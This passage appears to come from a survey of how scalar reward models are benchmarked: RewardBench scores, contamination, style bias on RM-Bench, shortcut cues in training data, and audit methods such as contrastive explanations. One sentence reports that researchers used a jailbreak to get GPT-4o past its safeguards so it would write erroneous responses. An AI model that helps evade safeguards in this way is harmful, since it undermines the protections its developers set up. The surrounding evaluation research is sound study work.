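| RM-R1 (32B, DeepSeek version) | 2025 | 90.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | – | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | – | 79.5 |
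| LMUnit (72B) | 2025 | – | 82.1 |

INF-ORM, QRM, Claude Opus 4 and the larger 2024 Skywork model are too close on RewardBench 2 to rank. Skywork-V2 is clearly ahead of them, but its two-point lead over LMUnit could be due to chance. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each generative judge, one asking for the best of the four responses and one asking for separate ratings, and reported the better result, which gives the judges a slight advantage.

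Skywork-V2's 84.1 was still the highest score among the scalar models that *Skill-RM* compared in June 2026, but Skywork's experimental version, trained on all 40 million pairs, reached 86.5. In August 2026, a Stanford database held results for 188 models on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 and did not class the benchmark as saturated. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, tests a new kind of reward model on RewardBench 2, PPE and RMB.

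Newer papers do not always run the benchmark the same way. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 500 prompts for development, so it tests on only 1,263 of the 1,865 prompts, and its scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

### Why scalar models score so highly

Scalar reward models are trained to score the chosen response above the rejected one, which is the same task RewardBench measures. Chat models that serve as judges usually lack this training. In Lambert and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 75.4 as a judge, while FsfairX, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, scored 83.6.

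Training on preference pairs helps explain why scalar models beat untrained judges on RewardBench, but it doesn't make them better at comparing responses in general. GPT-4o, an untrained judge, scores almost six points below Skywork's first eight-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, but it leads 67.7 to 62.1 on PPE's human votes and 73.8 to 69.2 on RMB. RMB's labels come from another GPT-4 model, though, and may favour GPT-4o. Training on preference pairs also can't explain why one scalar model beats another, since nearly all of them are trained this way.

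A stronger backbone improves benchmark accuracy up to a point. Skywork trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same 26 million pairs. The RewardBench score rose from 85.2 for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 93.4 for the one with four billion. Doubling the size to eight billion added only 0.3 points, although the RewardBench 2 score still rose by 2.7. The model family also matters, as Skywork's comparison of backbones showed.

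Among models of the same size, the training data makes the largest difference. Training the eight-billion-parameter model on Skywork's 80,000 selected pairs instead of the older mixture of 700,000 raised its score, and nearly all of the gain came from the Chat Hard category. Chat Hard contains 15% of the test pairs but determines a quarter of the score, so a 20-point gain there added five points to the total. Data suited to one kind of test item can therefore raise the overall score a great deal.

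The top models on the leaderboard are also less independent than they seem. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. For example, QRM-Gemma builds on a Skywork model, and INF-ORM uses Skywork's pairs. Liu and colleagues infer from this that open reward models had made little progress since September 2024. With so many similar entries, luck affects which model ranks first. If 16 equally good models made unrelated errors, the luckiest would typically score about 0.8 points above its true accuracy. Related models share many errors, so the effect is probably smaller, but the top scores are only a few tenths of a point apart.

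### Test prompts in the training data

While Skywork's researchers were writing their 2024 paper, the RewardBench team warned them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the requests and the responses. The RewardBench team suspected that the model had trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. This is plausible because RewardBench borrows from older collections that include prompts from Alpaca, a widely used training set. The exact cause is unknown.

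Liu and colleagues then searched their training prompts for sequences of seven or more words that also appear in RewardBench. In the first release of their data, 5,402 prompts had a match. They removed all the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra, which left 445 matching prompts in the second release. But the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell much less, from 673 to 460. Most of the removed training prompts must have matched the same few test prompts, or test prompts that other parts of the data also matched.

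They retrained both models on the cleaned data and expected lower scores if the overlap had helped. The scores rose instead:

| Model | Data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | First release | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 8B | Second release | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 27B | First release | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
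| Gemma 27B | Second release | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, but did not examine the pairs closely enough to confirm this. The rise may also be due to chance or early stopping, which they mention only for the second run. On the seven benchmarks in their 2025 comparison, the cleaned data lowered the smaller model's average by 1.0 point and raised the larger model's by 0.7.

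Overlapping prompts are a mild form of contamination, because the training pairs can contain different responses from the test pairs. A model could learn what a good answer to a prompt looks like, but it would not simply memorise which test response is correct. Other datasets also overlap with RewardBench. The mixture of 700,000 pairs has 15,349 matching prompts, which cover 800 RewardBench prompts, yet the models trained on it scored five to six points lower than Skywork's. There is therefore little evidence that overlap produced Skywork's high scores. The benchmark could still have influenced them, since developers can also choose data and settings that suit a test without copying its prompts.

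Liu and colleagues had this doubt about their own unreleased models that scored above 96, and wanted to test them in RLHF first. A year later, the released Skywork-V2 model scored a similar 96.4 but did much better than earlier models on other benchmarks.

The 2025 data excludes every pair whose prompt shared a 13-word sequence with any of the benchmarks. A later check searched both prompts and responses for shared sequences as short as five words, used a language model to dismiss common phrases, and found no further contamination. A paraphrased test question could still pass this kind of filter.

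### Whether a higher score carries over

Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same. The table shows their results for several of these models. The last column averages scores on RMB, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the two parts of PPE.

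| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | 84.7 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 90.4 | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| Skywork 2024, cleaned data (8B) | 93.1 | 71.8 | 63.8 |
| Skywork 2024, cleaned data (27B) | 94.3 | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 95.1 | 76.5 | 68.9 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3 (0.6B) | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.0 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama (8B) | 96.4 | 84.1 | 84.0 |

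ArmoRM is almost six points better than FsfairX on RewardBench but two points worse on the other five tests. The larger 2024 Skywork model is nearly ten points better than FsfairX on RewardBench but less than one point better on the other five. The smallest Skywork-V2 model has less than a hundredth of INF-ORM's parameters and scores almost ten points lower on RewardBench, but it scores higher on the other five tests.

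RewardBench 2 follows the original RewardBench more closely than the other tests do, partly because it comes from the same institute and its Focus domain uses the method behind much of Chat Hard. Good scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are therefore weaker confirmation than good scores on RewardBench and PPE.

The benchmarks agree much better on which reward models are bad than on which good model is best. Malik and colleagues report that, across 17 reward models they trained, RewardBench scores had a correlation of 0.97 with RewardBench 2 and 0.94 with PPE's human votes, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But three of the 17 were very weak models, included as controls, and such models do badly on every test. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.9 with RewardBench 2 but only about 0.3 with the human votes. The 0.3 is very uncertain, because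 the remaining 14 models' scores on the votes span only four points.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own. They suspect that the other developers had tuned their models to the first version. Frick and colleagues found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when the models were used to train a language model.

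Skywork-V2's improvement across many benchmarks is better evidence of its quality than a high score on any one of them. But part of its lead on PPE's human votes, where it scores 77.3 against INF-ORM's 64.2, may come from having learned what similar voters prefer. Those votes come from Chatbot Arena, and Liu and colleagues' own tests showed that training on votes from a public chatbot contest helps most on this part of PPE.

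Some differences between reported scores come from the software used to run a model. Zhou and colleagues reported an RMB score of 60.2 for Skywork's first 27-billion-parameter model, while Liu and colleagues reported 69.5. Their scores for the eight-billion-parameter version differed by only 0.1. The fault in QRM's code mentioned earlier could also explain why QRM-Gemma scored only 52.3 on PPE's human votes, barely better than guessing.

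### What a user can conclude from a score

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A reward model that often ranks RewardBench's clear mistakes above correct answers is unlikely to be useful elsewhere, assuming the software ran it correctly. A score above 90 shows that the model can handle these comparisons, but it is little help in ranking the model against others with similar scores.

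Skywork-V2's score of 84.1 on RewardBench 2 means roughly that it picked out the correct responses 84% of the time, averaged over six domains. It does not mean that the response it scores highest for a new prompt has an 84% chance of being right. Nearly every benchmark item has exactly one correct response, whereas in ordinary use all the candidates may be good or all may be wrong. A user who cares about one domain should also look at that domain's score, since the average gives the 102 Ties prompts as much weight as the 495 Focus prompts.

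The most relevant test uses a sample of the user's prompts, with responses from the language model that the reward model will score. With 400 labelled pairs of responses and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is two percentage points. That is too imprecise to separate closely matched reward models, but it would reveal one that scores high on benchmarks and performs poorly on the user's task.

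## Testing judgement of small but decisive differences

A reward model can score above 90 on RewardBench and still have trouble telling which of two answers is better when they differ by a single word. Judging such small differences places at least three separate demands on a model.

One test is whether a reward model notices a small error. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give the example of two one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ only in one term: the correct one says "quantum superposition" and the wrong one says "quantum entanglement". URM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, scored them almost equally, at 4.48 and 4.47.

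Another is checking whether a response follows an exact instruction. If a user asks for an answer without the letter u, a single "because" makes an otherwise excellent answer wrong.

The third is ignoring style when substance determines which answer is better. Liu, Yao and colleagues also gave URM a longer version of the wrong explanation, with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. URM scored it 4.66, higher than the correct answer.

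### RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard conditions

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 441 for safety, 529 for mathematics and 228 for code. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the good and bad responses, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which response came from a stronger model. For the chat pairs, the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several solutions to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect. The two solutions are separate attempts, so they may differ in more than the decisive step.

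Each response comes in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Rejected: short | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
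| **Chosen: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The better response has the more elaborate style in the easy condition, and the worse response has it in the hard condition. A model whose scores depended only on length and formatting, and rose with both, would get 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens, while the wrong answers with Markdown average 489.

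Liu and colleagues at Skywork ran the benchmark on their own models and on older ones:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2024, cleaned data (Gemma, 27B) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 69.2 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |

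The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 scored 94.3 on RewardBench, but in the hard condition it preferred the wrong response 58% of the time. That is too far from 50% to be chance, since the standard error is at most about 1.6 points. INF-ORM's score fell 26 points from the normal condition to the hard one. (The paper's text gives 36 points, which doesn't match its table.) Chen and colleagues also tested INF-ORM and got lower scores of 91.8, 76.1 and 44.8, so it is uncertain whether the model is slightly above or below chance on hard pairs. Either way, it is much worse at judging substance when style favours the wrong response.

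The averages overstate how well the models judge small differences, because a quarter of each score comes from safety. The two answers in a safety pair usually differ greatly, since one refuses and the other complies. Chen and colleagues report 94.8% for INF-ORM on safety, but its average over the other three domains is only 62.9%. Skywork's first eight-billion-parameter model scored 46.6% on hard pairs overall, but Liu, Yao and colleagues found that it scored only 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs and 30.7% on hard code pairs.

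A high score in the hard condition does not prove good judgement either. SOLAR, a DPO-trained chat model used as a reward model, scored 57.5% on easy pairs, 67.6% on normal ones and 69.4% on hard ones. It did better when the correct answer was plainer in style, which suggests a bias towards short, unformatted text. A model that is not swayed by style should have similarly high scores in all three conditions.

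### Exact instructions, mathematics and ties

The domain scores of RewardBench 2 show the same unevenness. These figures come from Malik and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues at Skywork:

| Model | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties | Factuality | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM (70B) | 41.9 | 69.9 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 96.4 |
| QRM-Gemma (27B) | 37.2 | 69.9 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
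| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 49.1 | 77.0 | 72.9 | 79.8 | 96.4 | 94.0 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 66.2 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 |

INF-ORM and QRM score above 90 on safety and on focus, where the wrong responses are off topic. They score about 70 on mathematics and about 40 on precise instructions, where guessing would give 25.

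The precise-instruction test adds an exact requirement to ordinary requests. It has only 160 prompts, so each score has a standard error of almost four points, and the gap between INF-ORM and QRM means little. Claude Opus 4, a general chat model used as a judge, had the same score as INF-ORM, so the weakness is not limited to scoring heads. A developer who needs to enforce this kind of rule can check it with a program instead, as the benchmark does.

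Ties tests almost the opposite skill, treating several right answers alike. Large score differences between equally good answers can harm RLHF, because they teach the policy to give one favoured answer every time. This ability seems to depend heavily on the backbone. Skywork's four Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, scored 34.0, 48.7, 67.4 and 72.9 on Ties. The same increase in size raised the score on precise instructions only from 40.0 to 49.1.

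INF-ORM scores higher on Ties than either Skywork-V2 model in the table, although its lead over the Llama version could be due to chance. The Skywork models may score lower because every pair in their training data has a winner, so no pair directly teaches them that two answers are equally good.

### No room to work a problem out

The most common explanation researchers have proposed for these weaknesses is that a scalar model has to judge in a single pass. It applies the same layers to every token, whatever the question, and cannot write down an intermediate result. In the oranges problem, it has to work out in its hidden states that five people are sharing the fruit. A judge that writes out its reasoning can solve the problem first and then compare the answers.

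Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, call this difficulty "judgment diffusion". They argue that a model that must weigh accuracy, safety, style and other criteria at once examines none of them closely. Their direct evidence is that a generative reward model spread its written analysis thinly over many criteria on two parts of RM-Bench. Scalar models write no analysis to measure, so this evidence applies to them only by analogy.

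Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test while developing RM-R1, their generative reward model. They trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter chat model on the same preference data, one to state only its verdict and the other to reason in writing first. Reasoning raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 75.4% to 79.1%, but on RewardBench only from 90.9% to 91.4%. The one-pass explanation predicts this larger gain on RM-Bench, the subtler benchmark.

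Part of the gain may instead come from explanations by stronger models, which the reasoning version also learned from. A model trained on those explanations and then on verdicts alone scored 76.7% on RM-Bench. The verdict-only model also scored well above INF-ORM, which got 70.9% in the same paper, even though neither reasons in writing. Reasoning in writing does not guarantee good judgement either, since the seven-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 70.2%, about the same as Skywork's first eight-billion-parameter scalar model at 70.1%.

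### JudgeBench and extra time to reason

Results on JudgeBench show more precisely where reasoning helps. This benchmark takes pairs of correct and incorrect answers from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared their models with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that reasons in text before it answers and has three settings for how much it reasons:

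| Subject | o3-mini, low | o3-mini, medium | o3-mini, high | Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0 | 62.3 | 67.5 | 76.6 |
| Reasoning | 69.4 | 86.7 | 89.8 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics | 83.4 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Coding | 83.3 | 92.9 | 100 | 78.6 |
| Average | 74.8 | 81.9 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

Moving o3-mini from the low to the high setting improved its score by 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but by only about four on knowledge. This fits the one-pass explanation, because writing helps a judge work out whether a program runs correctly but cannot supply a fact the judge never learned.

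The scalar model's results on knowledge, reasoning and coding fit the one-pass explanation. It beat o3-mini's high setting by nine points on knowledge and lost by 14 on reasoning and 21 on coding. It also won on mathematics, but by only one pair, since the percentages correspond to 50 and 49 correct answers out of 56. Under the one-pass explanation, one would not expect a model that judges in a single pass to keep up with a reasoning model on mathematics.

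This comparison dates from mid-2025, and o3-mini is old by the standards of late 2026. The results are still useful for comparing the four subjects, but they don't show how a scalar model would do against a current reasoning model.

### One label for a whole response

A second possible explanation is that the labels apply only to whole responses. If a rejected solution has twelve steps and the ninth is wrong, the label doesn't show which step is wrong. The network has to learn from many pairs what rejected responses have in common, and a difference in length or tone may be easier to learn than a wrong division. Xie and colleagues also found, in their work on the training loss, that near-identical pairs tend to produce small updates.

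Process reward models address this by scoring each step of a solution. Pan and colleagues describe two main ways to label the steps. People can mark each step as right or wrong, which is slow and expensive. Alternatively, a language model can complete the solution many times from each step, and the share of attempts that reach the known answer becomes the label. If six of eight attempts succeed after step 8 but only one of eight after step 9, step 9 is probably wrong.

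Step labels have their own problems. An attempt can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, and the estimates are least reliable for early steps. Pan and colleagues also warn that a model trained to classify each step separately may give high scores to steps that build on an earlier mistake.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two similar mathematics reward models, one trained on the correctness of whole solutions and the other on step labels. Each chose the best of eight solutions by a Llama model with one billion parameters. Without a reward model, the Llama model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 24.8%. The whole-solution model raised it to 35.2% and the step model to 33.0%. These results give no sign that step labels help, but this was not a fair test of step labels because Xu and colleagues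 used only the step model's score for the last step. A low score for an earlier step therefore had no direct effect on the choice.

### Surface cues that predict the label

A reward model can also learn a shortcut because it predicts the training labels well. *RRM* (2024) gives a simple example. If the longer response wins in 80% of the training pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. This rule is easy to learn and usually right, so the model may rely on it rather than on the content.

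Chen and colleagues found an even cruder cue in the cleaned version of Skywork's 2024 data, on which INF-ORM was also trained. In all the pairs from Magpie Ultra, the rejected response contained a stray marker that normally opens a turn in a chat, and the chosen response did not. The rejected responses also tended to run on into further turns of conversation. These pairs made up about 30% of the dataset and were mostly about mathematics and code, the two subjects in which models scored lowest on RM-Bench. A model could score these pairs correctly from the marker alone, whether or not the calculations were right, and this would not help it on a benchmark without the marker. Chen and colleagues left the pairs out of their own training data but did not measure their effect on existing models, so the link with the weak mathematics scores is only plausible.

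*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if all the rejected responses are plainly bad, a model may learn about refusals or format but not about subtle falsehoods. Much of Skywork's 2024 data compares the best of five responses with the worst, so probably few of its pairs have a small but decisive difference.

Some cues come from the annotators, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses what happens when they judge partly by habit. Suppose a short correct answer deserves a score one point higher than a long wrong one, but hurried annotators favour the longer format as if it were worth two points. The log-odds that they choose the correct answer are then $1-2=-1$, so they choose it only 27% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these choices perfectly by giving the correct answer a score of 1 and the wrong one a score of 2. The developer therefore can't detect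 the error from the fit, and collecting more labels of the same kind only strengthens the evidence for the wrong order.

The paper also derives a test for whether any set of scores can explain the annotators' choices. Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log-odds that annotators prefer A to B. If every response has a single score, these log-odds are differences between scores, so around any loop of comparisons they must cancel:

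$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=0.$$

Uneven attention breaks this rule. Suppose careful judges would give A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, making the three terms 1, 1 and −2. If annotators skim the last comparison and express only half their preference, the terms become 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1 instead of 0. A Bradley–Terry model trained on such data fits compromise scores, which can even reverse the order that careful judges would choose. But the test would not catch the hurried annotators in the earlier example, because their steady preference for a format has exactly the same effect on the comparisons as a difference in quality.

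### Correct solutions and consistent ones

If reward models rely on surface cues, their scores might follow the look of good reasoning more than its correctness. Xu and colleagues tested this by altering the input and having the same two mathematics reward models choose among eight solutions again:

| What the reward model received | Whole-solution model | Step model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
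| Solution without the question | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question, without the first half of the solution | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question, without the second half of the solution | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with a different question | 24.0 | 23.2 |

The whole-solution model improved on the Llama model's unaided 24.8% by 7.4 points without the question, compared with 10.4 points with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on consistency and completeness, and understand the problem less well than people assume.

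The last row of the table complicates this conclusion. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions eliminated the benefit, so the reward models' scores must depend on the question when it is present. The models seem able to judge solutions without it, perhaps because solutions usually repeat the relevant numbers and tidy solutions are more often correct. In another experiment, replacing the numbers in a question changed the scores more than removing the question did. Xu and colleagues treat this as sensitivity to consistency, but a good judge should also change its score when the solution no longer fits the problem. They measured the size of the score changes but not their direction, so the result is compatible with both interpretations.

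A judge that looks only for internal consistency would still miss some important errors. In the oranges problem, the wrong response correctly divides 18 by 4 to get 4.5. A judge can find the mistake only by checking the division against the question, which includes Tom among the people sharing. INF-ORM correctly scored that response below the other one. Xu and colleagues tested models trained on correctness labels in mathematics, not on general preference pairs, so their results may not apply to INF-ORM or QRM.

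### How much better data changed

The eight-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-V2 judges in one pass, learns from one label per response and uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It scores 86.5 in RM-Bench's hard condition, while Skywork's 2024 model, with the same backbone and the same kind of loss, scored 49.3. The main difference between the two is the newer model's training data. These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) that a Bradley–Terry model without reasoning suits only qualities that matter everywhere and are visible on the surface, such as politeness and detail.

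Liu and colleagues at Skywork think their results suggest that the new data made the model less biased towards style. The three conditions allow a rough check. Suppose the log-odds of a correct choice are $c+s$ in the easy condition, $c$ in the normal one and $c-s$ in the hard one, where $c$ is the effect of content and $s$ the effect of style. For INF-ORM, the log-odds are 2.46, 1.39 and 0.16, so $c$ is about 1.4 and $s$ about 1.15. For Skywork-V2, they are 3.48, 2.94 and 1.86, so $c$ is about 2.9 and $s$ about 0.8.

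If INF-ORM's style effect shrank to Skywork-V2's level and nothing else changed, its accuracy on hard pairs would rise from 54% to about 64%. If it instead kept its style effect but matched Skywork-V2 on content, its accuracy would rise to about 86%. By this estimate, the newer Skywork-V2 is somewhat less biased towards style, but most of its advantage comes from being much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

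The data can't be the whole explanation, however. Skywork trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same pairs, and it scored 70.1 on hard pairs and 49.1 on precise instructions, while the Llama model scored 86.5 and 66.2. Something about the backbone, or its fit with the data, accounts for these gaps of 16 and 17 points. The best result therefore shows what a scalar model can achieve, but other backbones trained on similar data may not match it.

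More data also helped with some demands more than others. When Skywork added the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, the Llama model's score on hard pairs rose from 86.5 to 93.5, but its score on precise instructions rose only from 66.2 to 67.8, well within the margin of error. Learning to ignore style may mainly require enough pairs in which style is misleading, whereas checking an exact rule requires reading the whole text, and each new rule needs a different check.

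In a smaller comparison, Liu, Yao and colleagues tested 13-billion-parameter models trained on four preference datasets, using either an ordinary scoring head or DPO's implicit reward. DPO scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher on RM-Bench across the four datasets. The choice of dataset made a larger difference, with scoring-head models ranging from 52.2% after training on votes from a public chatbot contest to 60.1% after training on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

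### When the user asks for a particular style

RM-Bench treats style as a distraction, but users sometimes ask for a particular style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tests whether reward models can adjust to such requests. Its 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four responses to the same basic request that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a short, formal response. Another asks for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers, which suits a long, casual one.

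Because all four responses stay the same while the prompt changes, a reward model with a fixed favourite style cannot do well. Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations:

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3, 8B), scalar | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama, 8B), scalar | 67.99 | 46.62 or below* | – |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
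| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |

\* The second-highest best-of-four score among the scalar models in the main results was 46.62.

Guessing would give 50% on pairs and 25% on the best of four. A scalar model has the best pairwise score. Qwen3-235B, a general chat model, has the best score for picking one response out of four, but its lead of 0.11 points is negligible. The last column shows how often three wordings of the same request produced the same ranking of all four responses. The scalar model is far more stable on this measure.

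Scalar models therefore did best overall, but many of the generative judges were ordinary chat models working from instructions, without training as reward models. Scores also depended heavily on how a model was asked to judge. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.81% on pairs as a verifier but only 43.77% when it rated each response separately, which is below chance, possibly because equal ratings count as errors. The results show that a trained scalar model can match much larger prompted judges, but not how it would compare with generative models trained for the task.

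The strongest scalar model scored 73.10% on chat pairs and 73.24% on safety pairs, but only 65.85% on reasoning pairs. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code answers were correct, so the responses differ only in presentation, and the low score doesn't show that the model has trouble finding mistakes. They suggest that correct derivations and programs leave less room for variety, which makes the stylistic differences harder to detect.

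The ranking of the two Skywork-V2 models also changes. The Llama version is well ahead of the Qwen3 version at ignoring style on RM-Bench, but two points behind it here, where the prompt makes style decisive. Language models wrote both the requests and the responses, and people inspected only a fifth of the items, so it is uncertain how closely these rankings match what real users want.

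## Finding out what a score responds to

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks responses correctly, but not what its scores depend on. INF-ORM scored the right answer to the oranges problem 4.97 and the wrong one 2.89. A reader can't tell from the 2.89 which sentence lowered the score, or whether leaving Tom out of the division affected it. A factual error and a dull style can lower a score by the same amount. Attribute scores such as ArmoRM's narrow down the possible causes, but they don't show what in the response each attribute score depends on.

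Jiao, Dong and colleagues (2025), a search team at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, report in *SHE* that they could not identify the reasons behind their scalar reward model's scores, which limited their ability to diagnose and fix errors. They were training a language model to judge whether a product matches a search such as "non-turtleneck sweater" and to write out its reasoning in steps. If some of that reasoning gets a low score, the model may have overlooked the "non" or misread the product description, and the two faults call for different training data. The team also trained a version with a generative reward model, which marks individual steps as right or wrong and gives a justification. Part of the diagnostic benefit comes from judging the steps separately, which a scalar process reward model can also do. On 13,000 samples, the version trained with the scalar reward model scored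 77.31 and the other 77.66 on a measure that gives equal weight to good, middling and bad matches, a gap that could be chance.

### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can learn what affects a score by editing a response and scoring it again. The table shows an example, with invented scores, for the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?"

| Version of the response | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
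| Correct answer in two plain sentences | 4.0 | – |
| Same meaning in different words | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| Two extra sentences that add no information | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| Same words with a heading and bullet points | 4.9 | +0.9 |
| 1899 in place of 1889 | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| Refusal to answer | −2.0 | −6.0 |

The reworded version is a control, which shows how far the score moves when nothing important changes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores imply only a 57% chance that a judge would prefer the right year to the wrong one, but a 71% chance that a judge would prefer bullet points to plain text. If the effects add up, the wrong answer with bullet points would score 4.6, higher than the correct answer in plain text. The developer should score that combination too, because effects often don't add up.

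A scalar model gives the same text the same score each time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so any larger change after a response is edited must come from the edit. Such a change is better evidence than a correlation between length and score across a dataset, where the longer responses may also be more accurate.

The audit does not show why the edit had its effect. The score may depend on whether the year is correct for the question, or only on whether the text contains "1889". Asking about a building that opened in 1899 would help separate these explanations, because the preference should reverse if the score depends on correctness. Most edits also change several things at once. The extra sentences, for example, make the response both longer and more repetitive.

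The results may not hold for other prompts either. For example, a refusal should lower the score for this prompt but raise it when the request is dangerous. An audit can also find only the effects of edits that someone thought to try.

### Contrastive explanations

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of audit in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explaining comparisons between two responses instead of single scores. For each of 15 attributes, such as correctness, clarity and harmlessness, GPT-4o rewrites the response that the reward model preferred to make it worse, and the other response to make it better. A rewrite that reverses the model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual. The model's sensitivity to an attribute is the share of pairs in which rewriting for that attribute reverses the preference.

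The researchers tested three small reward models, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. They found reversals in both directions for 69% and 80% of pairs on two datasets of short conversations, and for 33% on HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer. Two simpler ways of generating rewrites found them for at most 26% of pairs on any dataset. The only model trained on the harmlessness data was also the most sensitive to harmful content on that dataset, which is some evidence that the method works.

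The rewrites also revealed some strange preferences. The same model correctly preferred a refusal to help someone bet on dog fights, but it scored the refusal higher when GPT-4o made the wording disrespectful or added incorrect information. Jiang and colleagues found that two models with eight billion parameters also favored disrespectful rewrites.

In another example, two of the models scored a response higher for protecting the privacy of a phone number's owner. One reversed its ranking after changes to tone and assertiveness, while the other did so mainly when the rewrite involved sensitive information. Their scores for the original pair would not have shown this difference.

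These rewrites change much more than one word. On the short conversations, their average word-level distance from the original was above 0.6, where 0 means identical text. A rewrite meant to make a response less clear may therefore also change its length or accuracy, and the method can't fully separate these effects.

### Reward Auditor

A few edited responses can't show whether a model has a general weakness. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, introduced a statistical test for this purpose. They apply one kind of change to a whole set of preference pairs and measure how the model's confidence in the correct choice changes. If $d_i$ is the score difference for pair $i$ before the change and $d'_i$ the difference afterwards, the loss of confidence and the effect size are

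$$\Delta_i=\sigma(d_i)-\sigma(d'_i),\qquad e=\frac{\text{mean of }\Delta_i}{\text{standard deviation of }\Delta_i}.$$

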